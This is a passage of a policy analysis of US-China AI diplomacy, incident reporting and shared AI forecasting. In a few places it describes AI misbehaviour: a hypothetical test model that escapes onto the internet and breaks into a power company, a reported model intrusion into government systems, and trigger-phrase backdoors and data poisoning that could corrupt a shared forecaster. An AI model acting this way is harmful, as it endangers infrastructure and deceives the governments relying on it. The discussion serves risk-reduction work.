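Monitoring worked better in the Sinai than in Ukraine partly because it was harder to obstruct. A commander who wanted to hide tanks in eastern Ukraine could turn a patrol around, while one in the Mitla Pass would have had to get past sensors he did not control. But the parties' aims mattered more. Egypt and Israel wanted to avoid being surprised, and the Americans could prevent that by reporting what was in the passes. In Ukraine, Moscow was preparing to attack, and better sensors would have recorded more of the violations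 without giving it a reason to stop.

Interpretation caused the most trouble when a finding would hurt one government's interests. American and Soviet experts agreed on methods in 1958 and again through the Group of Scientific Experts, when neither government stood to lose from the result. They disagreed in 1959, when each adjustment to a formula changed the number of foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. The Vienna center leaves the final judgment to governments, which keeps the people who handle the data out of such disputes. Washington and Beijing can still disagree about what happened on 22 June 2020, but both accept that the network recorded two faint tremors.

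## What have rival states agreed on AI risk so far?

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced that they had agreed to hold regular talks about advanced AI and to open an incident channel, a line for telling each other quickly about a dangerous event involving AI. Each government's text on the subject is three sentences long and leaves out most of what would determine whether the channel works.

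### How the talks began

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, according to an account from Fudan University. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the conversation drifted to politics and trade. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the dialogue as another way to stabilize the overall relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. The Americans treated it as specialized work on security and risk.

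In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, and that diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Neither government can check whether the other is complying, but each has its own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war. Those reasons also made the statement easy to make, so it is weak evidence that the two could agree on anything harder.

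*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Trump administration held no talks devoted only to AI until September 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander date the change in attitude to 7 April, when the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released publicly. Anthropic gave selected organizations access so that they could protect their systems, but none of them was Chinese, and it turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. Beijing now knew of a powerful hacking tool that it could not examine, and Washington had to consider what would happen when others built one.

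After the two presidents met in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an "intergovernmental dialogue". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency". Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues.

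### The two texts

Late on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Beijing published its own text the next day. The two texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, match almost clause for clause. Both establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", promise another exchange in or by November, and record an agreement to set up a channel for incidents.

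The two governments' announcements of the channel differ mainly in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a White House statement that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless in a press release, but it could cause problems in an incident channel, which needs messages in an agreed format.

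China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives its account of the summit's results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, so the AI channel appears to be separate from the military channels.

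Bessent gave the fullest official description of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command of them. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. China's public summary does not mention testing before release.

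Bessent also said that each government would swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel is therefore for notification rather than data exchange, so each government learns only what the other chooses to tell it.

Almost everything else was still open on 17 November. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The day after the White House published its text, Berkowitz (2026) had noted the lack of a reporting threshold in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria, one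 side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The published texts also do not require the side receiving an alert to respond.

American and Soviet officials settled the message formats for the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in a single spring, so gaps like these need not take long to fill. But they had a treaty that already defined what each side had to report. No such treaty exists for AI, and the hardest part of the work is deciding what counts as an incident.

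### The November round

Whether the promised November exchange took place depends on whether the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November counts as one. Bessent had said that the meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and The Korea Times had interpreted the September text as referring to that meeting. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange.

The next day, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A small strike that a machine ordered on its own would break the first promise but perhaps not the second.

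The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the channel. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. The 2026 pledge is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the two countries' presidents publicly affirmed the 2024 statement, while the evidence for the 2026 pledge is so far mostly one American official's description. Neither government's account of the summit mentions any separate expert session in Shenzhen or any progress on the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

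### What the channel should carry

The idea of an incident line is older than the agreement. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed one a few weeks after the Geneva meeting. The most developed scheme comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group. Karson and Koh published it as provisional advice in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* after the Beijing summit in May.

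The proposal defines an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly gets worse at its job doesn't qualify. The examples given are an autonomous system that breaks down, thieves spreading a stolen model worldwide, and a hijacked AI system attacking power or water networks in several countries. Use of the proposed channel would be voluntary. It would carry technical facts, not intelligence or accusations, and the two governments would deal with a state's clearly hostile acts outside the channel.

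Existing hotlines between the United States and China are poorly suited to AI incidents. Karson and Koh report that calls on the telephone link between the two defense ministries require 48 hours' notice. Beijing did not answer calls on the hotline after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Officers at the other end would also lack the technical knowledge to judge what an AI incident meant.

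Karson and Koh therefore want civilian agencies to run the channel. They suggest the State Department, which already runs the US risk reduction center, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI companies. The Chinese foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the lead regulator. They expect military lines to be disrupted first when relations worsen. But after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended civilian talks on climate change and narcotics as well as military talks. Karson and Koh accept that politics could disrupt any channel between the two countries.

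In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose modeling the dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which naval and air officers from the two countries meet to discuss dangerous encounters. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow in subject and of practical use to both sides. The agreement's history only partly supports this argument. China canceled the meetings in 2022, but they resumed in 2024, so perhaps the most we can expect of a narrow forum is that the two sides will revive it after a crisis.

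*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a California research organization, urges the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Karson and Koh likewise want routine exchanges to keep the line "operationally warm". Operators in Washington and Moscow test their line every two hours, and have shown that this takes little effort and works. Routine exchanges would also let Washington and Beijing learn each other's vocabulary when nothing is at stake.

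The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments first agree on how to define urgent safety concerns. This seems the right place to start because the other rules depend on it.

### A worked example

Suppose an American company is testing a new model's hacking skills on a private network. The engineers have overlooked a connection to the internet, and overnight the model breaks into the computers of a power company in a Chinese province. Such an incident can happen without any ill will. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

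The table follows the imagined case through its first week.

| When | What the Americans could report | What the Americans would fear to reveal | What the Chinese would fear to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | Nothing, unless the company calls its government at once | That a leading company lost track of its own model | That an intruder got in, or that nobody had noticed |
| First day | The time, the addresses involved, the fact that the model has stopped, and a person to call | How much or how little the government can see inside its AI companies | Which machines matter, since an anxious question about one address shows that it is important |
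| First week | A list of every machine the model entered, what it copied, and how to close the hole | How good the model is at hacking, and a software flaw that American spies may also be using | How far the intruder got, and how well or badly the power company defended itself |

The first delay is domestic, because Washington cannot report what the company hasn't told it. Karson and Koh admit that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped. Meanwhile, engineers at the Chinese power company may already have traced the break-in to American addresses, in which case the first American message will look like an excuse.

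A second difficulty is that a spy agency whose operation had gone wrong would also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officials initially think there is a 90% chance that the break-in was deliberate. They assume Washington would send an "it was an accident" message after 90% of real accidents and, because a denial is easy to make, after 80% of exposed operations. The message would then lower their estimate only from 90% to about 89%. Now suppose the message includes the full list of machines. An intelligence service would be very reluctant to reveal that list, so it might do so after only 10% of exposed operations. If Washington would still send the list after 90% of real accidents, the estimate would fall from 90% to 50%.

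These figures are invented, but they show why a useful notice has to contain something that a guilty sender would want to keep. A message is also much easier to believe if it arrives before anyone in China has noticed the break-in, because a spy would have no reason to send it. So the Americans would do best to report early and in detail, even though their own lawyers, the company and the intelligence agencies would all be advising them to wait.

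The example also shows two problems in Karson and Koh's scheme. Their channel is "not a venue for attribution", but the most valuable sentence in the American message would be "this was not our government", which is attribution. An exception for statements about oneself would probably solve this. The reporting threshold is harder to fix. If the model looked around the power company's computers and damaged nothing, it endangered neither life nor property, so under their definition Washington would have nothing to report, even though Beijing would be alarmed. The Joint Data Exchange Center's rule for reporting other countries' launches had a similar weakness. A lower threshold, such as any unauthorized entry into the other country's government or infrastructure systems, would produce more messages. Most would be routine, but exchanging them would keep the channel in working order.

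The case would be different with the countries reversed, because almost all Chinese models are open source, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, and anyone can download and modify them. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese model to break into an American hospital, the developer in China would have no record of it and Beijing would have nothing to report. The two governments have also not said whether this would count as an incident involving one of China's "own" models.

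### Critics of the talks

Few critics object to the talks themselves. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market institute in Washington, accepts talks on shared concerns and crisis management because they would not constrain American AI development. It warns against letting them lead to enforceable limits, which other countries could use to catch up. It points out that the Washington Naval Treaty and the ban on biological weapons also began as talks.

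The fear of drift has some basis. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hopes the dialogue will lead to constraints on China's AI development and modest constraints on America's. They disagree with McGuire and want each side to describe its own methods without asking for anything in return, with export controls on AI chips off the agenda. So far the administration has kept export controls separate from the dialogue. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting went ahead.

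Others worry that sharing information could expose secrets. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but thinks distrust could still hold the talks back. One common proposal is for each country to share how it tests its models and keep the results private, though the methods can also be sensitive. A good method for finding out whether a model can help make a biological weapon may also show someone how to get that help, and a list of tests shows what the testers fear. Incident notices are less of a problem because each concerns a single event, and the other side will often have seen part of it already.

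Some people on each side suspect the other of wanting the talks for a hidden purpose. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected Washington to tighten its controls on China anyway. Karson and Koh describe an American worry that Beijing will demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They answer that neither government can use the channel as leverage if both feel threatened by the same accidents. As evidence that China does feel threatened, they cite Xi's warnings about "technological loss of control" and a 2025 national emergency plan that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan shows that Beijing is worried about AI accidents, but not that it would make political sacrifices to hear about American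 ones.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, argues that intense competition is the reason to talk, and that it would be "deeply irresponsible" to race ahead without discussing the risks. This is a good answer to people who oppose talks, but it does less to answer the suspicion that talks serve as cover, since both governments can now point to a dialogue while they keep building more powerful systems as fast as before. The September texts place no limit on either government, which is why R Street finds the talks acceptable. Trump said that month that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

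The governments also want different things from the dialogue. Bessent speaks of testing methods and alerts. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), the foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" as well as protection against risks. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* favors a working group that begins with information sharing that demands little of either side and builds up to real cooperation. Washington and Beijing could both accept the information sharing, but they would probably disagree about what should follow it.

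### Shared scientific assessments

An incident channel covers events that have already happened. Governments can turn to two international expert bodies for a view of what advanced AI might do next, but the United States has distanced itself from both.

The older project is the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned it after hosting a 2023 summit on AI safety, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, which came out in February 2026. An advisory panel with members from about 30 countries and several international organizations comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. China supported the 2026 edition. The United States backed the first edition but, according to Bengio, commented on drafts of the second and declined to endorse it.

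Where experts disagree, for example over how likely humans are to lose control of an AI system, the report describes the competing views and the evidence for each. That makes it much easier to finish than the joint assessment of Iran's missiles, in which twelve scientists had to agree on every word. It also gives governments less to act on, because an official who dislikes one view can always cite another. The report outlines several ways AI might develop by 2030, from a slowdown to a sharp acceleration, but it does not give its own probabilities for them, so unlike with the 2009 forecasts for Iran, nobody will be able to say later whether it was right.

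The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2. China voted in favor. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Members serve as individuals, and no more than two may come from the same country. The panel includes two Americans and two Chinese, so experts from both countries are working on the same assessment despite the US government's opposition to the panel.

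The panel's mandate is to summarize existing research once a year in a form that is relevant to policy, without recommending policies or making forecasts. Like the seismologists of the Group of Scientific Experts, its members can agree on terms and methods before any finding hurts a particular country. But the seismologists had their own instruments and the support of both superpowers. The AI experts depend heavily on what companies choose to publish about their models, and the companies with the most capable models are in the country that voted no.

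## Could rivals run an AI forecasting system that both would trust?

The International AI Safety Report gives no probabilities for its scenarios, and the UN panel on AI may not make forecasts. An AI forecasting system could supply many such probabilities cheaply. But before the United States and China could both rely on its forecasts, each would need evidence that the system was accurate and good reason to think the other had not tampered with it.

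### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose one team gives a border clash a 2% chance and another gives it 20%.

| Forecast | Score if there is no clash | Score if there is a clash |
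|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02² = 0.0004 | 0.98² = 0.9604 |
| 20% | 0.20² = 0.04 | 0.80² = 0.64 |

The team that forecast 2% scores slightly better if there is no clash and much worse if there is one. Over many similar questions, it scores better overall if clashes happen less than 11% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. A team gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes, so it has no reason to exaggerate if it cares only about its score. The score also rewards calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated team gives a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.

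### AI against skilled human forecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its "dataset" questions are generated automatically from sources such as stock prices or ACLED, a database of political violence. Its "market" questions come from forecasting platforms where people bet on events or post probabilities. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites early ForecastBench scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public, where lower is better, so a large difference in skill looks small on this scale.

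The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters led AI by 0.017 points, or about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. But in July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

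Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. The institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty, but it accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for the fall. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

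A more serious problem for rival governments is that an AI forecaster may simply copy market prices. ForecastBench can show entrants the current market price, and Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 ForecastBench entrants and found none that reliably beat the price, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters didn't either, so this isn't a weakness of AI in particular. But no busy betting market covers whether a particular missile brigade will leave its base, so a system that mostly repeats market prices would be much less useful for that question.

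The tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus are a better test because people and AI systems answer the same new questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 AI bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The topics included geopolitics and nuclear risks. Metaculus combined the ten best bots into one team and the ten professionals into another. On its head-to-head scale, where zero means the teams did equally well, the bots scored −1.25, up from −20.03 a year earlier.

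*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a score of −0.26 for the bots, a gap far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse, scoring −12.08. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that AI couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks it is close, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

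The best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on short-term public questions. It is less clear how well they forecast wars and crises. Metaculus broke down its spring scores by type of question but not by subject. The bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and better on numerical ones (+3.47), though the samples were small. Warning questions are mostly yes-or-no.

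The most detailed recent test on armed conflict used models that are now old. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) gave Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o the name of a country and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths from conflict would rise more than 30% above the recent level. Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases from conflicts that the English-language press rarely covers, such as those in Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no rise in any of the 120 cases from heavily covered countries, and missed the five rises that occurred. A simple statistical formula based on recent violence, with no information about which country it was, did better than either model. The formula had the advantage of fresh data, but when Nemkova gave the models recent event counts, their overall results got worse.

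Newer systems that search the news may no longer have this problem, but both models judged countries by reputation, which is exactly what a rival government would worry about. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites models' tendency to revise their forecasts too little when new evidence arrives, another weakness that matters for warning. It also explains that researchers distrust tests on past events because a model may have read about the outcome during training, and telling it to ignore that knowledge doesn't reliably work.

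### Why nobody can score the forecasts that matter most

Rivals would most like to know the chance of something like a nuclear war, and for that the Brier score is almost useless. Suppose one system puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 1%. The chance of a quiet year is 0.999 according to the first and 0.99 according to the second. After n quiet years, the evidence favors the first system by a factor of

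(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ

Suppose one forecast puts the yearly chance of nuclear use in war at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. After n years without nuclear use, the evidence favors the lower estimate by a factor of (0.999/0.99)^n. This factor reaches 20 only when n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99), or about 331 years. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and those 81 years favor the lower estimate by only about 2 to 1.

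One partial remedy is to score forecasts of precursors, events that could lead to a catastrophe but usually don't, such as false alarms or collisions between warships. But the risk of catastrophe also depends on how likely each precursor is to end in one, which these scores don't measure. Suppose two systems both forecast two serious false alarms a year, and so get the same score on false alarms. If one estimates that 1 in 2,000 such alarms would lead to war and the other 1 in 200, their estimates of the annual risk of war from false alarms will be 0.1% and 1%.

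Another remedy is to ask conditional questions, such as "If the two navies suspend their talks, will their ships collide within six months?" These test whether a system can predict how a crisis develops, but the answers can be checked only if the condition comes true. The 2009 joint report on Iran's missiles, for example, estimated how long Iran would need to build a warhead if it tried, and that estimate was never tested.

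Short-term indicators give results much faster. A system could forecast every week whether either country will withdraw embassy staff, postpone a missile test or call up reservists, and it would have hundreds of scored forecasts within two years. Pooling unrelated questions also partly avoids the 331-year wait. If a system gave 331 separate events a 0.1% chance each and none happened, that would support 0.1% over 1% as strongly as 331 years without nuclear war. It would show that the system assigns 0.1% sensibly in general, but not that 0.1% is the right probability for nuclear war.

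These methods can therefore show that a system is unreliable more easily than they can prove that it is reliable. If its forecasts of embassy withdrawals are badly wrong, both governments have a reason to ignore its forecasts of war.

### National bias

A system could be accurate on average and still treat one rival unfairly. Much of the evidence concerns the developer's influence. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They compared each model before and after post-training, when the developer teaches a model how to answer people. In one scenario, a military aircraft strayed into another country's airspace and was shot down, and the model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably.

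Most of the models were close to neutral before post-training. Afterwards, all three Western models had moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models had moved toward it. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which ended up favoring China at odds of about 18 to 1. The other Chinese models finished near neutral or against China. With only seven models, the link between where a developer was based and which way its model moved could be luck.

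Other tests do not show the same pattern. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power from one side to another, and found that geopolitical bias did not depend on whether the developer was American or Chinese. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) compared four models' answers with UN Security Council records. The models, including a newer Qwen, portrayed China and Russia as more obstructive, and the three Western permanent members as more supportive, than their voting records showed. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models, and all of them answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

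Beijing therefore couldn't assume a Chinese model would be fair to China, and Washington couldn't assume one would be biased toward China. They would have to test the particular model they meant to use, and in more than one language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 15 of 17 models handled questions about Taiwan's sovereignty differently in Chinese and in English.

A useful test of whether a model treats rival states even-handedly already exists. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) asked models to analyze hypothetical war crimes and other violations of international law, then swapped the names of the two countries and asked again. An even-handed model should give the same analysis both times. All seven open-weight models they tested, from the United States, Europe and China, were less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension than about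 fictional or friendly ones.

### Escalation in simulated crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what eight models would advise in a nuclear crisis, using 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. In half of the scenarios, the model had to advise a nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, and both extremes came from Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended using the weapons in 2% or more of cases.

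In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Much of DeepSeek's apparent aggressiveness reflected this inconsistency, since 78% of its nuclear answers came on questions where it also gave non-nuclear ones.

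In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis over many turns. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never accommodated the opponent or withdrew.

These results are a good reason not to let a language model advise on a nuclear crisis unsupervised, but they are weaker evidence about forecasting. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the models with and no human experts answering the same questions. They also caution that a model that treats states differently isn't necessarily biased, because some states, such as Pakistan, do threaten early nuclear use. The fixed answer choices also left out conditional offers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers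 and each time proposed conditional cooperation.

A model might also rate China's conduct as unjustified and still forecast it accurately. A rival government would want to know whether, over hundreds of questions with known outcomes, the system overestimates the probability of hostile acts by one side. None of these tests measured that, although anyone with a record of a system's forecasts could measure it by sorting them by country.

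### Four possible arrangements

The four arrangements below are hypothetical and meant for comparison. None comes from a published proposal, though parts of each exist elsewhere. In the first, each government makes its own AI forecasts and they exchange the results. In the second, both run the same open-weight model on the same documents. In the third, an outside organization runs the system for them, and in the fourth, officials from both sides use one system together.

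| Weakness | Exchanging national forecasts | Same open-weight model | Third party | Joint staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Misleads one side's forecast at a time, unless both use the same sources | Misleads both sides at once | Misleads both, and the operator has to notice | Either side can bring false reports into the room |
| Hidden faults in the model | The other side cannot inspect the model | Both can test it, but a planted fault may escape them | Both depend on the operator's tests | Officers see answers, and may not know how the system fails |
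| Secrets revealed by questions | Limited to the agreed list | None, if each side runs private questions at home | The operator sees every question | Each side sees what worries the other |
| Strategic answers | Easy, because a government can send any number it likes | Difficult, so each side will fight over the documents instead | Possible if a government can pressure the operator | Officers can argue for a convenient interpretation |
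| Shared errors | Smallest risk, but models resemble each other | Greatest risk | Depends on how many different models the operator uses | High if both crews defer to the system |

### Exchanging national forecasts

The main advantage of separate forecasts is that one side may catch the other's mistake, but this works only if they make different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. A group of n equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of r is worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. The three models were therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

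*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many newer models also make highly correlated forecasts. The best combinations included accurate models, such as Grok 4, whose forecasts differed more from the others'. American and Chinese systems might differ more, particularly if each used its own country's intelligence, but that can't be assumed.

Combining forecasts can add little when the models make similar mistakes, as epidemiologists have already found. During the pandemic, the US government's COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined forecasts from many research groups. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that the combined forecast of cases improved on a simple baseline by 34%, compared with 33% for the best single model. The improvement could have been about 97% if the models had been unbiased and made unrelated mistakes.

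Answers meant to mislead a rival are harder to deal with. Suppose a government plans a blockade, privately puts the chance at 90%, and tells its rival 5%. When the blockade begins, its Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.9025 instead of 0.01. No government would give up surprise to protect its forecasting record, so scoring doesn't make a government's forecasts of its own behavior credible.

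So the exchange would be most useful for dangers that neither government controls, such as an epidemic, a terrorist group's access to a dangerous AI model, or a third country's missile program. Even for these, a forecast can support a government's policy, as Russia's low estimates of Iran's missiles did.

### Running the same open-weight model

Two governments that share an open-weight model can check each other's forecasts, rather than take them on trust, by downloading the same file, feeding it the same documents and seeing whether they get the same answer. They would also have to use the same software and random seed, since Jensen and colleagues found that one model often gives different answers to the same question. Alternatively, each could run a question a hundred times and compare its average with the other's.

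An open-weight model need not be much less accurate than a closed one. When Metaculus ran its own bots with the same instructions in spring 2026, DeepSeek's open-weight model came fifth, with an average score of 7.22 against 11.32 for the best closed model, and the margins of error overlapped. Bladon and Bent's results suggest that the two governments might do well to start from a model that hasn't had post-training and do the post-training together. This is speculative because they tested only small models, and they acknowledge that the models may have had biases before post-training that their questions didn't bring out.

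Rivals would find it difficult to rule out a hidden fault. A developer could train a model to behave normally except when a certain phrase appears, and such a fault is hard to see even with access to the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Swapping country names in test questions would catch a crude bias, but it would probably miss a trigger that the testers never typed.

The documents the system reads are an easier target. A state that wanted a reassuring forecast could place enough calm news stories in the agreed sources to get one, without touching the model. It could also try to influence the text that developers train the model on. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the balance between Russia-leaning and Ukraine-leaning answers varied with the language of the question, and it cites evidence that Chinese state-coordinated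 media already appears in training data. If the system relied on prediction markets, a government could change the forecast by betting in a thinly traded one.

The features that make the arrangement's forecast easy to check also make it less accurate. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) compared groups of AI forecasters that all saw the same evidence with groups that split it up. Forecasters with the same evidence made nearly identical mistakes, so averaging their forecasts didn't improve accuracy, and their groups had clearly worse Brier scores. Two governments that agreed on one model and one set of documents would get the same answer every time, and could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation that the answer was right.

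For that reason, a shared model seems better as a reference point than as a replacement for national forecasts. If the shared model's forecast is 5% and a government's own analysts estimate 40%, somebody should find out what the analysts know or fear. The government can do this without telling its rival that the gap exists.

### Giving the system to a third party

An outside organization could run several different models and keep a public record of their scores, as Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute already do for general questions. It could also publish its results without accusing anyone, as the International Data Centre does for nuclear tests. The operator, rather than the governments, would choose the documents, so either side would find it harder to slant them.

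The operator would see what each government asked. If a navy wanted the probability of storms in a particular strait in the second week of April, the question would reveal more than the answer, because it would suggest that the navy planned to operate there then. The operator could avoid this by answering only a fixed public list of questions, but this would leave out whatever either government was most worried about. It could also accept private questions mixed with decoys, but a clever analyst might learn to tell them apart.

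Like a mediator who cares only about peace, the operator might also report a low probability of attack regardless of what its models produced. A published record of hundreds of ordinary forecasts would reveal a habit of doing this, but not a one-time lie during a crisis. The rivals would also have to agree on where to put the computers. When a joint US–Russian data center came up in wider negotiations in 2026, *Did the United States and Russia Just Agree to Collaborate* (Sherman 2026) called the idea a substantive threat to American national security. That project had nothing to do with forecasting, but a jointly run forecasting center would face the same objection, and the objection would be stronger if the center held intelligence.

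### A joint staff using one system

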